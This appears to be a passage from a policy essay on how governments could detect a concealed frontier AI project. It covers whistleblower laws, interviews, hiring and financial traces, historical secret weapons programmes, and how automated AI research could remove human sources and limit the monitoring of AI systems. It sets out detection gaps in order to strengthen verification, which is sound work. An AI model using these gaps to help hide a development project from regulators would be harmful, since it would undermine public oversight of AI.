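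The European Union's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange further messages with officials. The EU's general whistleblower directive also protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants, and was due to cover reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. LawAI notes that the directive also protects relatives, which SB 53 does not. This could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

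The AI Act might not regulate an unreleased experimental model that a researcher reports to the AI Office. The report could still alert officials to the project, but they might have no legal basis to investigate.

### Whistleblowing in a company of twenty

Suppose the founder of a 20-person company and three colleagues are the only people who have read the results of a safety test. If the results reach a regulator, the founder has three obvious suspects. LawAI expects that companies can often work out who wrote an anonymous internal report, especially if few people are allowed to use the reporting channel. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try to identify the author, and it doesn't require outside authorities to keep a report confidential.

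The California, Illinois and EU rules wouldn't normally require a company this small to have an internal reporting channel. Such a channel would be of little use anyway, because a complaint would probably go to the person it was about. An outside channel is more useful, but its anonymity won't protect someone whose report contains facts that only three people know. Officials could reduce this danger by asking several companies the same questions at once, so that the questions didn't reveal that someone had talked.

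As written, New York's law offers the best protection at a company of twenty people, since it covers contractors and doesn't depend on a job title. Protection under California's law is uncertain, because if there is no safety team, a court might decide that everybody shares responsibility for safety or that nobody has it.

Losing a job may deter whistleblowers less than losing shares. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An employee's shares in a start-up worth billions of dollars could be worth many years' pay, and a scandal might make them worthless even if the company obeyed every whistleblower law.

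Rewards could partly offset this. Scher recommends the model used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But California's maximum fine is $1 million, so at the same rates the reward would be at most $300,000, less than a junior researcher earns in a year at OpenAI or Anthropic. A frontier developer with no revenue faces no fine for breaking SB 53's main duties, so the reward would be zero. A fixed payment for information that proved to be true and important would work better.

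A single source could be enough to reveal a small company's secret project, because with 20 staff, almost anyone might be able to describe the whole thing. In a large organisation, managers can divide the work so that few people understand all of it.

### Interviews and hiring patterns

Under Scher's proposal, inspectors would ask researchers with relevant skills what they had worked on since the restrictions began, rather than wait for someone to come forward. An official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent misconduct. One hundred interviewers, each conducting 200 interviews a year, could speak to 20,000 researchers. This would be cheap compared with developing frontier AI, but it would treat thousands of innocent people as possible suspects.

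Barnett thinks a government might have trouble recruiting top researchers in secret because so few people can advance the frontier of AI. If ten well-known specialists left their jobs within a few months and named no new employer, former colleagues would probably notice. Tracking departures would work less well if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

It would also work less well against a project that hired little-known people, as SSI has. SSI was not trying to hide its existence, but it was secretive, and journalists still found out roughly how many people worked there. This suggests that even a secretive employer has difficulty controlling everything its staff, their friends and job candidates tell others.

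### Financial records and investors

Banks, landlords, payroll companies and tax offices would have records of payments connected with a hidden project. These records are most useful when officials already suspect someone. A $140 million payment for computing, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, could have an innocent explanation, but investigators might compare it with the company's stated business and the number of AI researchers on its payroll.

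Financial evidence has gaps. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave none of the formal records that financial investigators use. A ministry can classify its budget, and a profitable company can fund research without outside money. Financial records also reveal a lot about people's private lives, so officials should need a specific suspicion and a warrant before examining an individual's accounts.

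A start-up that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors, who may demand to see its research. NVIDIA, an investor in SSI, has had access to work that no regulator is known to have seen. Investors could make good witnesses, because they can compare the company with others and can't be fired by its founder. But they have usually promised confidentiality, and reporting the company to the authorities could reduce the value of their own shares.

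California's whistleblower law doesn't protect investors as such, whereas the EU directive covers shareholders. A modest improvement would be to protect investors and their technical advisers when they report a serious danger to a regulator. Requiring them to report everything they saw would go too far, because founders would show them less and officials would receive many reports of ordinary trade secrets.

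### Three secret projects

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat and the Manhattan Project were all much larger than any neolab. The table gives approximate figures.

| Project | Size | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi nuclear weapons programme | Thousands of scientists and engineers | About nine years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections |
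| Biopreparat | 30,000 people or more | About 15 years, to 1989 | A senior scientist defected |
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 workers at its peak | Three years from the public, to 1945; much less from Soviet intelligence | Spies told Moscow; the United States told the public |

Iraq expanded its secret work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, but they checked only what Iraq had declared, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that most experts considered obsolete. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer told American officials about the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away. An AI project could similarly escape notice if overseers were looking for huge training runs and the project didn't need one.

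The Soviet organization Biopreparat developed biological weapons behind a real civilian business in medicines and vaccines. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI incident might likewise reveal a dangerous system without showing who built it.

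The Manhattan Project was better hidden from the American public than from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this probably meant secret work on a bomb. Soviet spies later supplied details. A similar lack of papers would be much weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because companies now keep many results private for commercial reasons.

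### Why a small AI project could be easier to hide

These cases show that very large projects can stay hidden for years, but all of them belonged to governments that could control information and punish people who talked. A private company can threaten to sue or take back shares, but its staff can resign and move to a rival. Still, a company of 20 has far fewer people to keep quiet. If each person has the same independent chance p of revealing the secret in a year:

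chance that the secret lasts = (1 − p)^(number of people × years)

With p at 1%, a group of 20 would keep a secret for two years about 67% of the time, and a group of 500 almost never would. At that rate, about six of Biopreparat's 30,000 staff would have talked each week. They evidently talked much less often, partly because many didn't know the organisation's purpose and the penalties were severe. The formula is only an illustration, since one person's decision to talk can encourage others.

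AI work also leaves fewer traces than weapons work. Inspectors can find radioactive particles on equipment years later, but no equivalent test would show that a building once housed a frontier model. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips and little else that is visible from outside.

Searches can also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British agencies concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. The British government's 2004 review of the intelligence, which Scher cites on detection methods, found that some human sources had been unreliable. A tip from one former employee should therefore lead to an interview or a request for records, and officials would need much stronger evidence before accusing a company or another country.

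### How likely a concealed frontier project is

In 2020, GCRI saw no sign of a major government AGI project, and no concealed frontier project has come to light since. Neither Scher nor Barnett gives a probability that one exists. They agree on many of the difficulties, but Barnett gives some weight to the difficulty of secretly recruiting top researchers, while Scher considers secret data centres the most serious problem for verification and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban.

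Much of the disagreement in this field is about compute. If most good ideas need large experiments, a hidden group will eventually have to buy or rent enough chips that others may notice. If small experiments are enough, or AI agents can do the research with modest resources, the group could get much further without being noticed. Scher notes that the public evidence hasn't settled how far compute limits frontier research.

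A concealed private project at the frontier seems unlikely now. A private developer has little reason to hide its existence while its work is legal and publicity helps it raise money and hire people. It can keep its methods secret without hiding that it exists. Judging by the leading companies' record on public models, keeping up with them in private would also be expensive.

A concealed government project is more plausible than a private one, since a state can pay from a classified budget and keep chips at military sites. A state may also gain more from surprise. If frontier research were banned, most companies would probably stop, but the few that continued would have a strong reason to hide.

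### How governments could lose the ability to find one

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining advanced AI later. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Six more, including losing track of existing chips, would be difficult to reverse. The remaining four, such as a refusal to accept international inspections, could be reversed if leaders changed their minds.

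Several of these developments would make concealment easier. Governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Countries might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres even if they had nothing to hide, so their rivals could never rule out a secret project there. Barnett is somewhat encouraged by the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear weapons despite their mutual distrust.

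Automation could make human sources less valuable. Most AI research still needs people, any of whom might reveal a secret project. Scher writes that if AI systems could do all of the research, a covert project would need only compute. It could then have very few employees who could blow the whistle or be interviewed. Scher adds that people would have fewer moral and legal objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring researchers, but inspectors could monitor only systems on chips they had already found.

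Barnett warns that there may be no way to tell in advance when governments will lose the ability to restrain AI development, so he wants them to act early. His proposals include whistleblower protection, interview programmes, and mandatory reports on capabilities and chip stocks. He also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to use cloud services instead.

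The last proposal would disadvantage universities and small companies that want to own their equipment, and it would give cloud providers more power. It is also hard to justify unless a severe restriction on AI is a serious possibility. Better whistleblower protection is useful even if governments never impose such a restriction, but to help officials, it must be in law before a potential source has to decide whether to speak.
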